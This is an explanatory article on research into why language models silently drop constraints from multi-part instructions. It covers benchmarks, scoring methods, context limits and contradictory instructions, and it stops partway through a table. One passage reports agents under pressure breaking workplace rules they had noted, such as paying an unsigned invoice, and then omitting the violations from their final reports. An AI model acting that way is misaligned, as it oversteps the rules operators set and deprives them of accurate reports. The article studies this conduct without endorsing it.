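# Which constraints AI models silently drop from multi-part instructions, and why

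## What it means for a model to drop a constraint

A single instruction to a large language model, the type of system behind assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude, often contains several conditions. Models commonly meet most of them and miss the rest without mentioning it. Researchers study this problem as part of instruction following, the ability to respond as the user specified.

Suppose the owner of a small shop asks a model to reply by email to a customer whose new kettle arrived cracked. The model must write 80 to 120 words, quote order number 4471, apologise, ask for a photo of the damage, and not promise a refund date. It returns a polite 96-word email that includes the apology and the order number and gives no refund date, but leaves out the request for a photo. The model doesn't mention the omission, and the owner, reading quickly, sends the email.

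Each of the five conditions is a constraint, meaning one checkable condition in an instruction. The first four are requirements, which tell the model to do something, and the ban on refund dates is a prohibition, which tells it not to do something. If the model drops a requirement, something is missing from the response, but if it drops a prohibition, the response contains something it shouldn't, such as "your money will be back by Friday".

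The owner's conditions cover one email. If the shop ran an automated assistant to talk to customers all day, the ban on refund dates would be a standing rule, a constraint meant to hold for a whole conversation or session. It would probably be in the system prompt, the text that an operator (here the shop) places before a conversation to govern how the model behaves throughout. Customers do not normally see that text, so a customer who was promised a refund date would have no way of knowing that the assistant had broken a rule.

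The omission in the kettle email is silent in that the response looks complete and the software raises no error. *Stop reasons and fallback*, a page in Anthropic's documentation for programmers who use its Claude models, lists seven codes for why a response can end. One code marks a refusal and two mark text that hit a length limit, but none marks an unmet constraint. The kettle email would arrive with the code for a response that the model "completed naturally".

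### Failures that resemble a dropped constraint

An email of 123 words would also break the owner's length limit, but the limit has clearly shaped it. Jaroslawicz, Whiting and colleagues (2025) separated such near misses from omissions in *How Many Instructions Can LLMs Follow at Once?* They asked 20 models to write business reports containing up to 500 listed words. They counted a word as omitted if it appeared nowhere in the report, and as modified if a variant appeared instead, such as "accountable" for "accountability". With 500 words on the list, Llama 4 Scout omitted words about 35 times as often as it modified them. The ratio was lower for reasoning models such as o3.

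The line between modifying a required word and omitting it is not always clear. The checking program counted a modification when the text matched at least the first 80% of the required word. "Accountable" shares only the first nine of the fourteen letters in "accountability", so the rule, taken literally, would count the paper's own example of a modification as an omission. *Deconstructing Instruction-Following* (2026) avoids this distinction by scoring each formatting or wording constraint between 0 and 1. Most benchmarks record only pass or fail, so their failure counts include near misses.

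Some instructions contradict themselves, so no response can meet every constraint. A model can hardly be at fault for leaving one of the contradictory constraints unmet, but it can be at fault for not mentioning the contradiction. In one test case from *ConInstruct* (He, Zhang and colleagues, 2025), the user asks for an email with exactly five sentences and at least ten. GPT-4o wrote an email without mentioning the contradiction, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet pointed it out and asked which version the user preferred. Across instructions with one or two contradictions, GPT-4o answered without comment in 97.5% of cases, and the model that most often alerted the user, Claude 4.5 Sonnet, did so in only 45%.

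Contradictions are often harder to spot than a request for both five sentences and ten. *Instruction Stacking Collapse* (Anand and Chattaraj, 2026) describes a response in which GPT-5-mini met four of eight instructions. One of those four was to answer in JSON, a rigid data format, and the paper traces all four failures to that choice because, for example, JSON has no room for a document heading or a closing summary line. One of the failures was breaking a rule to write in lower case, and blaming JSON for that is doubtful, since JSON does not need capital letters. A benchmark that combines constraints at random will count some impossible demands as failures unless its designers screen them out. *COMPLEXIF* (Xu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) screened its tasks by keeping only those where a strong model satisfied every constraint in at least one of eight attempts.

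A model that doesn't mention a contradiction may still have detected it. In *Silent Arbitration*, Lee, Kum and colleagues (2026) gave five small and mid-size models two opposed roles at once, such as buyer and seller. When asked directly whether the roles were compatible, the models acknowledged the conflict in 72% of answers. During ordinary tasks under the same roles, they stated the conflict in 22% of answers and hinted at some tension in another 36%.

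A refusal is easier to identify because the model openly declines, so the user gets no answer but knows that the model refused. In an override, the model recognises the rule but breaks it anyway. The same situation can produce either. *Why Agents Compromise Safety Under Pressure* (2026) describes agents (models that use software tools to carry out multi-step tasks) that could not reach their goal without breaking a rule. When the task was not urgent, the agent refused and explained why, but under pressure it redescribed the rule as a negotiable guideline and went ahead.

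*Unfinished-Bench* (Lee, Hwang and colleagues, 2026) provides the fullest evidence on overrides. It placed 12 open models in simulated workplaces where the agent could finish its task only by breaking a rule, for instance by paying an invoice that still lacked a signature. Code checked the tool logs to determine whether the agent had touched the protected item. In runs where the software pressed the agent to finish, the researchers counted 1,016 violations of rules written in internal documents. In 98.3% of these, the rule had appeared in the agent's context before it first used a work tool. In 87 of a sample of 98 violations, the agent had written the rule down before acting. Agents often left the violation out of their final reports, so overrides, like drops, can go unreported.

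The shop owner could not tell from the finished email alone whether the model lost track of the photo request or decided against it. Asking the model afterwards would not settle this either. In *Models Recall What They Violate* (2026), models that had developed ideas over several turns of conversation restated their original brief with 97.3% accuracy, even though some of their work broke it. A model can therefore fail to meet a constraint without having forgotten it. But a correct restatement shows only that the constraint was available to the model, not that the model weighed it while writing and decided against it. The term "override" fits best where the transcript records both the rule and the decision to break it. Many benchmarks keep only the final response, so their counts mix drops with overrides.

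### Two scores for the same email

| Constraint | Kind | Can a short program check it? | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Run to 80–120 words | Requirement | Yes | Met |
| Quote order number 4471 | Requirement | Yes | Met |
| Apologise | Requirement | Not reliably | Met |
| Ask for a photo of the damage | Requirement | Not reliably | Not met |
| Promise no refund date | Prohibition | Not reliably | Met |

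The per-constraint rate is the share of constraints that a model satisfies, here 4 of 5, or 80%. The all-constraints rate is the share of responses that satisfy every constraint, here 0 of 1. If the model wrote a second email that met all five constraints, the per-constraint rate over both emails would be 9 of 10 and the all-constraints rate would be 1 of 2.

Xu and colleagues give each constraint *j* a value *v*<sub>*j*</sub> of 1 if the response satisfies it and 0 if not. A response with *k* constraints passes only if the product *v*<sub>1</sub> × *v*<sub>2</sub> × … × *v*<sub>*k*</sub> equals 1, so missing one constraint fails the whole response. As the number of constraints grows, the pass rate for whole responses therefore falls further below the rate for individual constraints. If a model met each of five constraints 80% of the time, and the misses were independent, it would meet all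 five in 0.8<sup>5</sup> of its responses, or about 33%.

Real results show the same gap. On the part of COMPLEXIF that covers matters such as tone and audience, 14 models satisfied 90.6% of individual constraints on average, but they satisfied every constraint in only 53.0% to 76.5% of tasks, depending on the model. On the part that covers exact formatting, even the strongest model met every constraint in fewer than half of the tasks. A headline figure is therefore hard to interpret without knowing which rate it is. The per-constraint rate is useful for finding which constraints fail, while the all-constraints rate is closer to what the shop owner cares about, which is whether the email can go out as it stands.

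### Programs and judges

A verifiable constraint is one that a short program can check exactly, such as a word count. *Instruction-Following Evaluation for Large Language Models* (Zhou, Lu and colleagues, 2023) introduced IFEval, an early and widely used benchmark built from 25 types of verifiable constraint. Such checks are consistent, but they can still be wrong. If an email must end with "P.S. I do like the cake" and the model puts those words in bold, the asterisks used for bolding can cause a plain text match to fail. The program then records a failure, even though a reader would see that the email ends as required.

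Zhou and colleagues therefore added a looser check, which strips such marks and also tests the response without its first or last line. This check can make the opposite error and wrongly pass a response that exceeds its word limit, because the program has removed a line. Anand and Chattaraj found in a pilot audit that sensible allowances for formatting changed 8.0% of their programs' verdicts. When people then rechecked about 500 verdicts from 19 programs, the verdicts of 18 programs matched the human labels every time, and those of the other matched in 80% of cases.

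No short program can reliably decide whether an email apologises, so for constraints like that researchers use an LLM judge, a language model that decides whether a response meets the constraint. These judges are least accurate when a response drops all or part of a constraint. For *MCJudgeBench*, Lee, Koh and colleagues (2026) had people label 653 constraints as met, partly met or not met. One instruction asked for two grammatical sentences without the letter "e". The response had two grammatical sentences but included "lone tree", so it failed one of the three constraints. The judges did best on met constraints, worse on unmet ones and worst on partly met ones, which they often marked as met. Overall accuracy hides this weakness because people had labelled 555 of the 653 constraints as met. A judge that always answered "met" would be right 85% of the time, and only three of the 11 judge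 set-ups tested did better.

How much to trust a judge depends on how hard the cases are. *Deconstructing Instruction-Following* reports agreement of 0.82 between its judge and human experts. In *RubricEval*, Pan, Lin and colleagues (2026) deliberately collected cases on which several judges had disagreed. On the hardest of these, GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored about 56% and Gemini 3 Pro scored 83%, where guessing would score 50%. The top score was o3's 85%, but it is probably inflated because o3 was one of the two models whose agreement determined the reference answers.

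Comparisons between models are less affected. Xu and colleagues scored the same responses with three judges. The choice of judge changed a model's score by 7.1 points on average, but the ranking stayed almost the same. A five-point difference between two studies that used different judges may therefore be due entirely to the judges.

### What a model reads when it writes

A model handles text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and writes its answer one token at a time. It computes each new token from its context, which is all the text it can read: the system prompt, the conversation so far, and the part of the answer it has already written. Attention is the mechanism that weights this text in the computation. As the model nears the end of the kettle email, the words "ask for a photo" may carry a lot of weight or very little. Researchers have to take measurements inside the model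 to find out whether low weight explains dropped constraints. The procedure includes no step that checks each constraint before the answer ends, unless the model writes out such a check itself.

A constraint's position in the prompt may also affect whether the model follows it. A primacy effect is better compliance with constraints stated early, and a recency effect is better compliance with those stated late.

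Context also has a maximum size, and an agent that works for hours can fill it. Many agents then use compaction, which replaces the history with a shorter summary so that the agent can keep working. Retention means that a constraint is still in the context afterwards. If the summary leaves out the ban on refund dates, and the ban appears nowhere else in the context, the model can't give it any weight.

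The evidence has to show how often models drop constraints, how much this varies with the model and the number of constraints, and which constraints are dropped. Safety rules, late clauses and prohibitions seem likely candidates, but confirming this requires tests that change one thing at a time. The causes are harder to establish because loss from the context, low weight in the computation, interference between constraints and deliberate override can all produce the same output. The remedy depends on the cause. Restating a rule may help if a summary deleted it, but will probably help much less if the agent had already written the rule down before breaking it.

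## Experiments that raise the number of constraints

If a model meets each constraint with probability *p* and its misses are independent, it meets all *k* constraints with probability *p*<sup>*k*</sup>. When *p* is 95%, it meets all of ten constraints in about 60% of responses (0.95<sup>10</sup>). When *p* is 99%, it does so in about 90% (0.99<sup>10</sup>). To meet all of 20 constraints in 90% of responses, it needs a *p* of about 99.5% (0.9<sup>1/20</sup>), or about one miss in every 200 constraints.

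| Reliability on each constraint | All of 5 | All of 10 | All of 20 | All of 80 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 59% | 35% | 12% | under 1% |
| 95% | 77% | 60% | 36% | 2% |
| 99% | 95% | 90% | 82% | 45% |
| 99.5% | 98% | 95% | 90% | 67% |

The all-constraints rate falls along every row of the table even though *p* never changes, so a falling all-constraints rate is weak evidence that extra constraints overload a model. Better evidence would be a falling per-constraint rate, where the model meets a given constraint less often when the prompt contains more of the others. Splitting a long list across several requests should help if the list's length lowers *p*, but it gains nothing if *p* stays the same, because the model still has to meet the same number of constraints.

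### Hundreds of required words

In July 2025, Jaroslawicz and colleagues measured the per-constraint rate with 10 to 500 constraints. Their benchmark, IFScale, is the business-report task with a list of words taken from US company filings. They lengthened the list in steps of ten and ran each model five times at every length. With ten words on the list, every model included at least 92% of them. With 500, the best model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, included just under 69% (the paper's abstract has 68%), and the worst, Llama 4 Scout, included 6.7%.

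The researchers sorted the declines into three patterns, which they call threshold, linear and exponential decay. In threshold decay, Gemini 2.5 Pro and o3 stayed near perfect up to 150 words or more and then fell. In linear decay, GPT-4.1 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet declined steadily. In exponential decay, models such as GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Haiku and Llama 4 Scout dropped quickly and then levelled off between 7% and 15%.

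The third shape looks different when the percentages are turned into numbers of words:

| Model | Included out of 50 | Out of 100 | Out of 250 | Out of 500 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3 (high reasoning effort) | 50 | 98 | 245 | 314 |
| GPT-4.1 | 49 | 95 | 185 | 245 |
| GPT-4o | 41 | 49 | 56 | 77 |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 39 | 43 | 42 | 43 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 27 | 27 | 23 | 34 |

Claude 3.5 Haiku included about 40 of the listed words whether the list had 50 entries or 500, so its percentage fell because the list grew. Its reports may have been too short to fit more. Haiku took about ten seconds to write a report at every list length, while Claude 3.7 Sonnet went from 17 seconds to 72. A model that stops after a page or two has no room for 500 required words, however well it keeps track of them. Even o3 wrote only about 1,500 tokens when the list had 500 words, so using them all would have required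 a listed word about every three tokens. o3's reports also became less coherent as the list grew, which happened to few other models.

As lists grew, models increasingly left words out instead of using variants of them. With 50 words on the list, GPT-4o used variants about twice as often as it omitted words. With 500, every model omitted words at least four times as often as it used variants.

A word's place in the list mattered most on lists of medium length. Jaroslawicz and colleagues divided the miss rate in the last third of the list by the miss rate in the first third, so a ratio above 1 means early words fared better. Early words had little advantage on very short lists. The ratio peaked at around 150 to 200 words, and for most models it fell back to between 1.0 and 1.5 beyond 300. GPT-4.1 mini, for example, missed late words 3.4 times as often as early ones on a 100-word list, but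 only 1.6 times as often on a 500-word list. Putting important items first therefore helps less once a model is missing words throughout the list.

IFScale's scores leave out refusals, because the researchers sent the prompt again whenever a model refused, returned a bare list or wrote an incoherent report.

### Newer models on the same test

These scores are now out of date, as Arize's *Models got an order of magnitude better at following instructions* showed in May 2026. Arize, which sells tools for monitoring AI applications, first repeated the original test on three of the 2025 models and got similar curves, with scores differing by under 3 points on short lists and about 10 points at 500 words. The newer models then included all 500 words, so Arize built a 10,000-word vocabulary to find where they would fail.

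Arize puts the new ceiling at about 2,000 words, roughly ten times the old one, but the models varied widely. DeepSeek V4 Pro began to drop words at about 750 and missed nearly half of a 2,000-word list. Claude Opus 4.7 included about half of a 5,000-word list. GPT-5.5 included 99% of the words on lists of up to 5,000, apart from one dip at 4,000. At 99%, a report still misses about 50 of 5,000 words, so almost all of those reports would fail under the all-constraints rate.

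Some of the failures were no longer silent. Claude Opus 4.7 often returned a refusal error code, apparently because a safety filter reacted to combinations of listed words such as "anthrax" and "cyanide". At very high counts, GPT-5.5 sometimes stopped partway and explained that it could not fit so many terms into a coherent report. Beyond 5,000 words, Gemini 3.1 Pro tended to use its whole output allowance on reasoning and return little or no report. A user would notice most of these failures, but could miss GPT-5.5's explanation when it came at the end of a half-finished report.

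Arize has promised a formal paper. Its published account rests on 92 calls to GPT-5.5 and 56 to DeepSeek V4 Pro, so each point on those curves reflects few runs, but the improvement is far too large to be noise. Arize acknowledges that it is less clear how far the improvement carries over to other constraints. Required words are about the easiest kind of constraint to satisfy in large numbers, because nothing the model writes later can undo a word already in the report, and the report can grow to make room for more.

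### Eighty mixed rules

*Prompt Design at Scale* (Eliav, July 2026) gave five models between 10 and 160 rules for a short essay. Five of the rules were always the same: a word-count range, a fixed first word, a fixed closing sentence, a set number of paragraphs and no exclamation marks. The rest required or banned particular words. A program checked each essay against every rule.

Claude Sonnet 5 met every rule in 94% of essays with ten rules, 75% with 20, 24% with 40 and none with 80. The rates for the other four models (Claude Haiku 4.5, Gemini 3.5 Flash and two open Qwen models) fell in much the same way. Eliav's abstract gives a rate of zero for every model at 80 rules, but the detailed results include four successes in 800 essays (160 per model). Gemini 3.5 Flash met all 80 rules in 1.9% of its essays, and the smaller Qwen model did so in 0.6%. No model met every rule in any of the 1,600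 essays with 120 or 160 rules.

A fixed failure rate compounding over more rules doesn't fully explain these results. If Sonnet 5 met all of ten rules in 94% of essays, its reliability on each rule was about 99.4%. At that reliability it would have met all 40 rules in 77% of essays and all 80 in 60%. The rules that Eliav added were also easier on average than the five fixed ones, so the expected rates should be even higher. Either the longer list lowered the model's reliability on each rule, or some lists contained rules that couldn't all be met together. The four successes show that some lists of 80 could be met in full, but there is no such evidence for the lists of 120 and 160.

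Eliav also tested the effect of layout by presenting the same rules as Markdown (headings and bullet points), plain text, flowing prose or a table. No layout was best for every model. The difference between Markdown and plain text was mostly small, and which did better varied with the number of rules, although the larger Qwen model met 4.8 points more of its rules in plain text when there were 160. Unlike the other models, Gemini 3.5 Flash did much worse with prose. With 40 rules, it met 18 points fewer in prose than in plain text. Many of the affected responses contained no essay, only a fragment of what looked like the model's internal checking of the rules.

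Moving the rules from the system prompt to the user's message had effects at least as large, which also depended on the model. At 160 rules, the move raised Claude Haiku 4.5's per-constraint rate by 6.6 points, lowered Gemini 3.5 Flash's by 8.7 points and made no clear difference to Sonnet 5's. Developers therefore need to retest an arrangement when they change models.

### Constraints tested alone and together

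Harada, Yamazaki and colleagues (2025), in *When Instructions Multiply*, tested the multiplication rule directly, using older models and shorter lists of constraints. In their benchmark, ManyIFEval, they gave models the same 216 writing tasks with one constraint, then two, and so on up to ten. They combined only constraints that can all be met at once, such as a required keyword, a set number of bullet points and a ban on commas, and used a program to check each one.

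The table sets the measured results beside two predictions, each made by raising a model's average per-constraint rate to the tenth power.

| Model | Rate for a lone constraint | Rate per constraint among ten | All ten, predicted from lone rate | All ten, predicted from rate among ten | All ten, measured |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3-mini (high effort) | 100% | 98% | 100% | 82% | 78% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 95% | 93% | 60% | 48% | 48% |
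| GPT-4o | 94% | 85% | 54% | 20% | 21% |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 95% | 75% | 60% | 6% | 2% |

Multiplication works well here if *p* comes from prompts that contain ten constraints. Rates for lone constraints are much too high. Harada and colleagues found the same in a finer version of the check, in which they multiplied the separate rates of the particular constraints in each prompt. Their estimates of the all-ten rate were off by an average of 34 points with lone rates and 2 points with rates from ten-constraint prompts. So on this benchmark, failures on different constraints were close to independent, but each constraint was harder to meet when the others were present. A developer who tests rules one at a time before combining them in one prompt will overestimate how often a model follows all of them.

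Measuring rates in ten-constraint prompts explains the result but saves no work, since the tester has to run those prompts anyway. A logistic regression, a standard statistical model for yes-or-no outcomes, took less work. Its only input was the number of constraints. When the researchers fitted it to prompts with up to nine constraints, it predicted the rate of following all ten to within 3 points on average. When they fitted it to prompts with up to five, the error was 15 points.

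The wrong marking method can also hide the decline. GPT-4o met all ten constraints in 21% of responses according to the programs, but in 66% according to an LLM judge.

An average can also hide one constraint that fails almost every time. In a second benchmark, StyleMBPP, models wrote short Python programs under as many as six style rules. Claude 3.5 Sonnet kept its lines to 79 characters in 97% of programs when that was the only rule, but in only 2% when there were five others. With six rules, it followed each rule 80% of the time on average. Raising 80% to the sixth power gives 26% for all six rules together, but only 1% of programs followed them all. One of the other rules required a licence notice, which a model could easily write in overlong lines, but Harada and colleagues did not isolate the cause. GPT-4o, which had done much worse than Claude 3.5 Sonnet on the writing tasks, followed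 all six rules in 68% of programs.

The share of programs that passed their functional tests stayed about the same as the researchers added style rules. But in other settings, constraints and tasks can interfere with each other. In *Did You Forget What I Asked?* (2026), three models followed formatting rules 2% to 21% less often when they had to do a second task at the same time. Kutomanov (2026) notes in *Instruction Capacity* that, in the same experiments, adding a formatting rule also cut one model's accuracy on arithmetic problems from 93% to 27%.

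### Two or three exacting constraints

Current models can fail even when a task has few constraints. For COMPLEXIF, published in November 2026, Xu and colleagues used only one to three formatting constraints per task but chose difficult ones. The 1,245 tasks in this part are conversations in which the user writes four to ten messages and introduces the constraints along the way. The researchers scored only the final response, which had to satisfy all the constraints.

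One constraint required the last word of each sentence to be the first word of the next. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote a poem that followed this rule almost throughout, but the program failed it because one sentence ended in "sea" and the next began with "Sea-light". Another constraint required a story of 26 sentences that begin with the letters A to Z in order. Twelve of the 14 models failed in all 369 of their combined attempts, while Gemini 3.1 Pro succeeded in 4 of 31.

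Averaged over the 14 models, the all-constraints rate was 33.4% for single constraints, 20.5% for pairs and 12.5% for sets of three. Gemini 3.1 Pro had the highest rates, at 59.3%, 42.5% and 31.6%. With three constraints, the two Gemini models kept about half of their single-constraint rate, and most of the others kept about a third, whether their single-constraint rate was high or low.

The per-constraint rate was 33.4% with one constraint, 40.1% with two and 37.6% with three, so Xu and colleagues conclude that adding constraints does not make each one harder to meet. But they kept only tasks that a strong model had solved, which weakens that conclusion. A set of three difficult constraints is less likely to pass this filter than a single difficult one, so the remaining three-constraint tasks may contain easier constraints. That could hide a decline of the kind Harada and colleagues measured.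 The benchmark was still hard. In an analysis of 1,168 of the tasks, none of the 14 models solved 36%.

The misses were not independent either. Models passed more tasks than multiplying the pass rates for individual constraints would predict, by 3 percentage points with two constraints and 6 with three. Xu and colleagues attribute this to some tasks making all their constraints hard, so that misses cluster in the same responses. Mariya I. (2026), in *Large Language Models Can Follow Instructions, But Not Many at Once*, reports a much larger relative departure from independence. Given sets of eight constraints, one model met about 41% of individual constraints and met all eight in 5.7% of cases, where independence would give less than 0.1%.

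Models met 37.5% of individual formatting constraints, compared with 90.6% of those on tone, audience and similar matters. Some of that gap may come from the grading method, since LLM judges tend to be lenient with partly met constraints, while a program can fail a whole poem over one word. Even on the tone and audience tasks, where models met most individual constraints, the rate of meeting every constraint fell from 75.7% with one to three constraints to 28.3% with 15 to 20.

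Models do not seem to have failed because they forgot earlier messages. In conversations of four to ten user messages, length had no detectable effect on formatting tasks, and models met constraints from the opening message as often as recent ones. The design can't fully separate these two findings, because the first constraint always came in the opening message and so was always as old as the conversation. The earlier replies were also fixed text from a strong model, and in the poem task they already followed the rules, so the model being tested had examples to copy. Xu and colleagues caution that results may differ in much longer conversations, since another benchmark found a decline over 50 turns.

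Reasoning before answering helped more than increasing model size. Letting Qwen3.5 27B reason raised its all-constraints rate on the formatting tasks from 22.3% to 37.6%, and the 9-billion-parameter version improved from 16.0% to 28.0%. Going from the 4-billion-parameter version to the 27-billion one without reasoning added only about 7 points. For GPT-OSS 120B, raising the reasoning effort from low to high lifted the rate from 12.7% to 23.1%. Reasoning likely helps because it gives the model space to plan around the constraints and check a draft before it answers. Harada and colleagues saw DeepSeek-R1 go through the constraints one by one in its reasoning, and it met all ten in 38% of responses, twice the rate of DeepSeek-V3, which does not reason first. However, reasoning lengthened the Qwen models' responses from about 700 tokens to more than 5,000, which makes them more expensive to generate.

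### What counts as one constraint

GPT-5.5 can include 500 required words without omitting any, while Gemini 3.1 Pro fails half of its tasks with at most three formatting constraints. These results are compatible because the number of constraints doesn't measure how demanding each one is. A required word only has to appear once, but a rule about how sentences join has to be followed at every full stop.

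*LIFT* (Goldstein, Belfer and colleagues, 2026) tested this difference on 17 models, including several from 2026. Some of its tasks ask for a document with an outline and attach each constraint to one section, such as writing the section on a tournament's history in German. Others have no outline, and every constraint applies to the whole response. Scores are the weighted share of constraints met. GPT-5.5 averaged 0.96 on the outlined documents and 0.71 on the other tasks, even though those had far fewer constraints. No model scored above 0.85 on a set of whole-response tasks.

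The small model GPT-5 nano showed the opposite pattern. Its score on short outlined documents fell from 0.71 to 0.47 as the number of constraints rose, while its score on the whole-response tasks was about 0.7, close to GPT-5.5's. The weak model seems to be limited by the number of constraints, and the strong one by how much text each constraint governs. This comparison is loose because the two kinds of task came from separate batches, and Goldstein and colleagues warn against placing their difficulty on a common scale.

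A more controlled part of the study comes closer to measuring whether *p* falls. It held the number of constraints in one section fixed and added more elsewhere in the document. Each step up in the number of constraints per section elsewhere lowered the fixed section's score by 5.5% for GPT-5 nano, 1.5% for GPT-5.5, and 0.4% for Kimi K3 and Claude Opus 4.8. For the strongest current models, then, adding constraints elsewhere does little to make a section's own constraints harder to follow.

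Kutomanov tried to define a standard unit of load. Each rule requires the model to replace one word with another in a meaningless text, and a program checks every place where the rule applies. Over 2,958 requests, GPT-4o mini could handle about 37 or 38 rules while making 95% of the replacements correctly. That number dropped to about 18 or 19 when every word in the text fell under a rule. GPT-4o mini is an old model, so the figures are weak evidence about current ones. But the drop again shows that the same number of rules can be a much heavier load when the model has to apply them more often.

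Real instruction files may be short enough to avoid the steepest declines. Programmers who use coding agents often keep instructions in a file that the agent reads at the start of every session. *Curating Always-Loaded Context for LLM Agents* (Liu, Yang and Zhao, 2026) cites two studies of real files that found no drop in compliance as the files grew, though only over small ranges of size. It also cites a survey of 1,867 software projects in which such files more than doubled in length over their lifetime and deletions became rarer as the files aged.

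## Experiments that compare kinds of constraint

How many constraints a model can handle depends heavily on the kind of constraint. Mariya I. Vasileva, whose result for sets of eight constraints appears above, compared 36 kinds in one benchmark, Constraint Saturation Evaluation (CSE). In the August 2026 version, 15 models wrote short texts under 1 to 12 constraints at a time, and programs ran 369,753 checks on the results. The kinds range from leaving out a given word to writing sentences whose word counts form a palindrome. A filter rejected combinations that no text could satisfy, such as banning a letter while requiring a word that contains it. It rejected about 98% of random draws of 12 constraints.

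Averaged over the models, the per-constraint rate with *k* constraints closely followed this curve:

72.0% × 0.922<sup>*k*−1</sup>

Each extra constraint cut the average rate to 92.2% of its previous level. Vasileva fitted this curve to prompts with up to eight constraints, and it predicted the rates for 9 to 12 constraints to within 0.2 percentage points on average. The share of responses that met every constraint fell much faster, from about 71% with one constraint to 5.7% with eight and 1.4% with twelve. For GPT-5.5, the strongest model, this share dropped below half at seven constraints. It dropped below half at six for Claude Opus 4.7, and at three or fewer for 12 of the 15 models.

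### Why 41% to the eighth power is the wrong prediction

The success rate for eight constraints is 5.7%, roughly 70 times the 0.08% (0.41^8) expected if models met each constraint independently at the average rate of about 41%.

Part of the difference comes from averaging over models with very different rates. If one model meets 80% of constraints and another meets 2%, their mean is 41%. The first would meet all eight constraints in 17% of its responses and the second almost never would, so their average success rate would be about 8%. In CSE, the rates at eight constraints ranged from 12% for DeepSeek V4 Pro to 80% for GPT-5.5. Raising each model's rate to the eighth power before averaging gives about 1.5%.

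The constraints differ just as much in difficulty. Models obeyed a ban on a single word about 90% of the time but hit an exact character count in only a few percent of attempts. The compatibility filter also mixes the kinds unevenly, so some prompts are much easier than others, and a single average rate doesn't show this variation.

Even so, the misses seem to cluster in particular responses. When given six constraints, GPT-5.5 met 85.8% of individual constraints. If its misses were independent, it would have met all six in about 40% of responses, but it did so in at least 50%. By the same calculation, Claude Opus 4.7 would have met all the constraints in 33% of responses when given five, but it also did so in at least 50%. Refusals would produce this pattern, because a refusal fails almost every constraint at once.

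### Which kinds fail

The table shows how often the 15 models met some of the constraints, first alone and then averaged over prompts of every length.

| Constraint | Met when alone | Met across all prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Leave out a given word | 98% | 90% |
| Use no digits | 99% | 83% |
| Include all the listed words | 98% | 80% |
| Write a set number of bullet points | 99% | 67% |
| Write an exact number of sentences | 100% | 54% |
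| Start the sentences in alphabetical order | 91% | 44% |
| Write an exact number of paragraphs | 100% | 40% |
| Begin each sentence with the last word of the one before | 86% | 30% |
| Never repeat a word | 47% | 28% |
| State the text's own word count correctly | 22% | 13% |

Models followed each constraint in the first seven rows more than 90% of the time when it was given alone, so a test of single constraints would not have separated them. When constraints were combined, compliance with structural rules fell by about 7.3% of its single-constraint rate for each added constraint, compared with about 3.6% for word rules. Compliance with ordering rules also fell about twice as fast as compliance with word rules.

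Vasileva attributes the difference to how long a model has to keep track of a constraint. A model has to attend to a required word only once, but it can break a paragraph count or a chain of linked sentences at any point up to the last line. To test this, Vasileva gave each response a partial score as well as a pass or fail. For example, a 48-word text scores 0.96 against a target of 50 words but still fails. Compliance tended to decline faster as prompts grew for constraints with a large gap between average partial score and pass rate (the correlation between this gap and the slope was −0.58).

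The gap is a doubtful measure of tracking, however, because it depends on how each program awards partial credit. A text with one banned letter among hundreds of permitted ones gets almost full marks. The letter ban has one of the largest gaps, 49 points, yet with eight or more constraints it kept 95% of its lone rate. The paper lists it both among the constraints that fall fastest and among three that barely fall at all. (Why models break bans on letters and words is a separate question, which the experiments on prohibitions address.)

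The ranking of broad categories of constraint is less stable than the rates for individual rules. In an earlier version of Vasileva's study, with 30 kinds of constraint and 14 models, compliance fell fastest for relational constraints, which require the model to work out how several items relate. It fell at 2.4 times the rate for word rules. In the later version, compliance with two of the four relational kinds, a logic puzzle and a description of a scene, fell about as slowly as compliance with word rules. Adding six kinds of constraint and changing the models reordered the categories.

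Tests on programming give a different ranking. *A Hierarchical and Evolvable Benchmark for Fine-Grained Code Instruction Following* (2025) sorted coding constraints into 27 types and tested six models. The models met more than 70% of concrete constraints, such as using a named language or library, and fewer than 40% of those on code quality, such as readability. LLM judges assessed code quality, so the grading method may account for some of the gap, as it may in COMPLEXIF. COMPLEXIF found the reverse for prose, where models did much better on tone than on exact formatting, so it is not safe to generalise that concrete constraints are easier.

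### Answers that ran out of room

Two models in CSE have oddly similar per-constraint and all-constraints rates. Both rates are 22.4% for DeepSeek V4 Pro, and they are 42.1% and 39.4%, respectively, for Gemini 3.1 Pro. Llama 3.1 405B, by contrast, met 46.4% of individual constraints but satisfied all the constraints in only 12.4% of prompts. On a fixed set of prompts, equal rates would mean that every response met either all of its constraints or none.

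Vasileva attributes the pattern to missing answer tags. The prompt required models to put their final text between two tags, and the program scored only the text between them. DeepSeek used the tags in 73% of responses and Gemini in 47%. When the tags were missing, the program scored the entire output, including any reasoning, and that output usually failed many constraints at once.

One likely cause of the missing markers is the output limit, which was 4,096 tokens for every model except Claude Opus 4.7. A model that reasons at length can reach the limit before it writes an answer. There is direct evidence of this for DeepSeek. When Vasileva raised its limit and changed nothing else that should have helped, the number of constraints at which it fell below 50% rose from three to five. Claude Opus 4.7 rose from tenth place to second when its limit went from 4,096 to 16,384 tokens, and the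 published ranking uses the result from the higher limit.

CSE included no such test of Gemini, so a cut-off is only a plausible explanation for its scores. *Clause Encounters of the Third Kind* (2026), a study of grammar correction, found cut-offs in both GPT-5 and Gemini Pro at a limit of 1,500 tokens. GPT-5 used all its tokens on hidden reasoning for 15 of 20 sentences and returned nothing, while Gemini stopped partway through 5 of its 20 answers. GPT-5 completed 19 sentences with 4,096 tokens, and Gemini completed all 20 with 8,192.

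The method of averaging also narrows the gap between the two scores. The overall per-constraint rate pools individual checks, so a prompt with 12 constraints counts 12 times in that rate but only once in the all-constraints rate. Because long prompts have the worst results, this weighting lowers the per-constraint rate more than the all-constraints rate. DeepSeek's identical rates therefore partly reflect the weighting and partly reflect lost answers.

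Refusals are another kind of failure that isn't a silent drop. They made up about half of the failures on satisfiable prompts for GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4 Pro, 17% for GPT-5.5, and less than 1% for the Llama models. CSE's average curve therefore combines silent drops with refusals and unfinished answers.

### When two constraints cannot both hold

CSE also includes 444 prompts whose constraints provably cannot all be satisfied. When two constraints directly contradicted each other, the models mostly dropped the same one.

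| Contradiction | Usually kept | Usually dropped |
|---|---|---|
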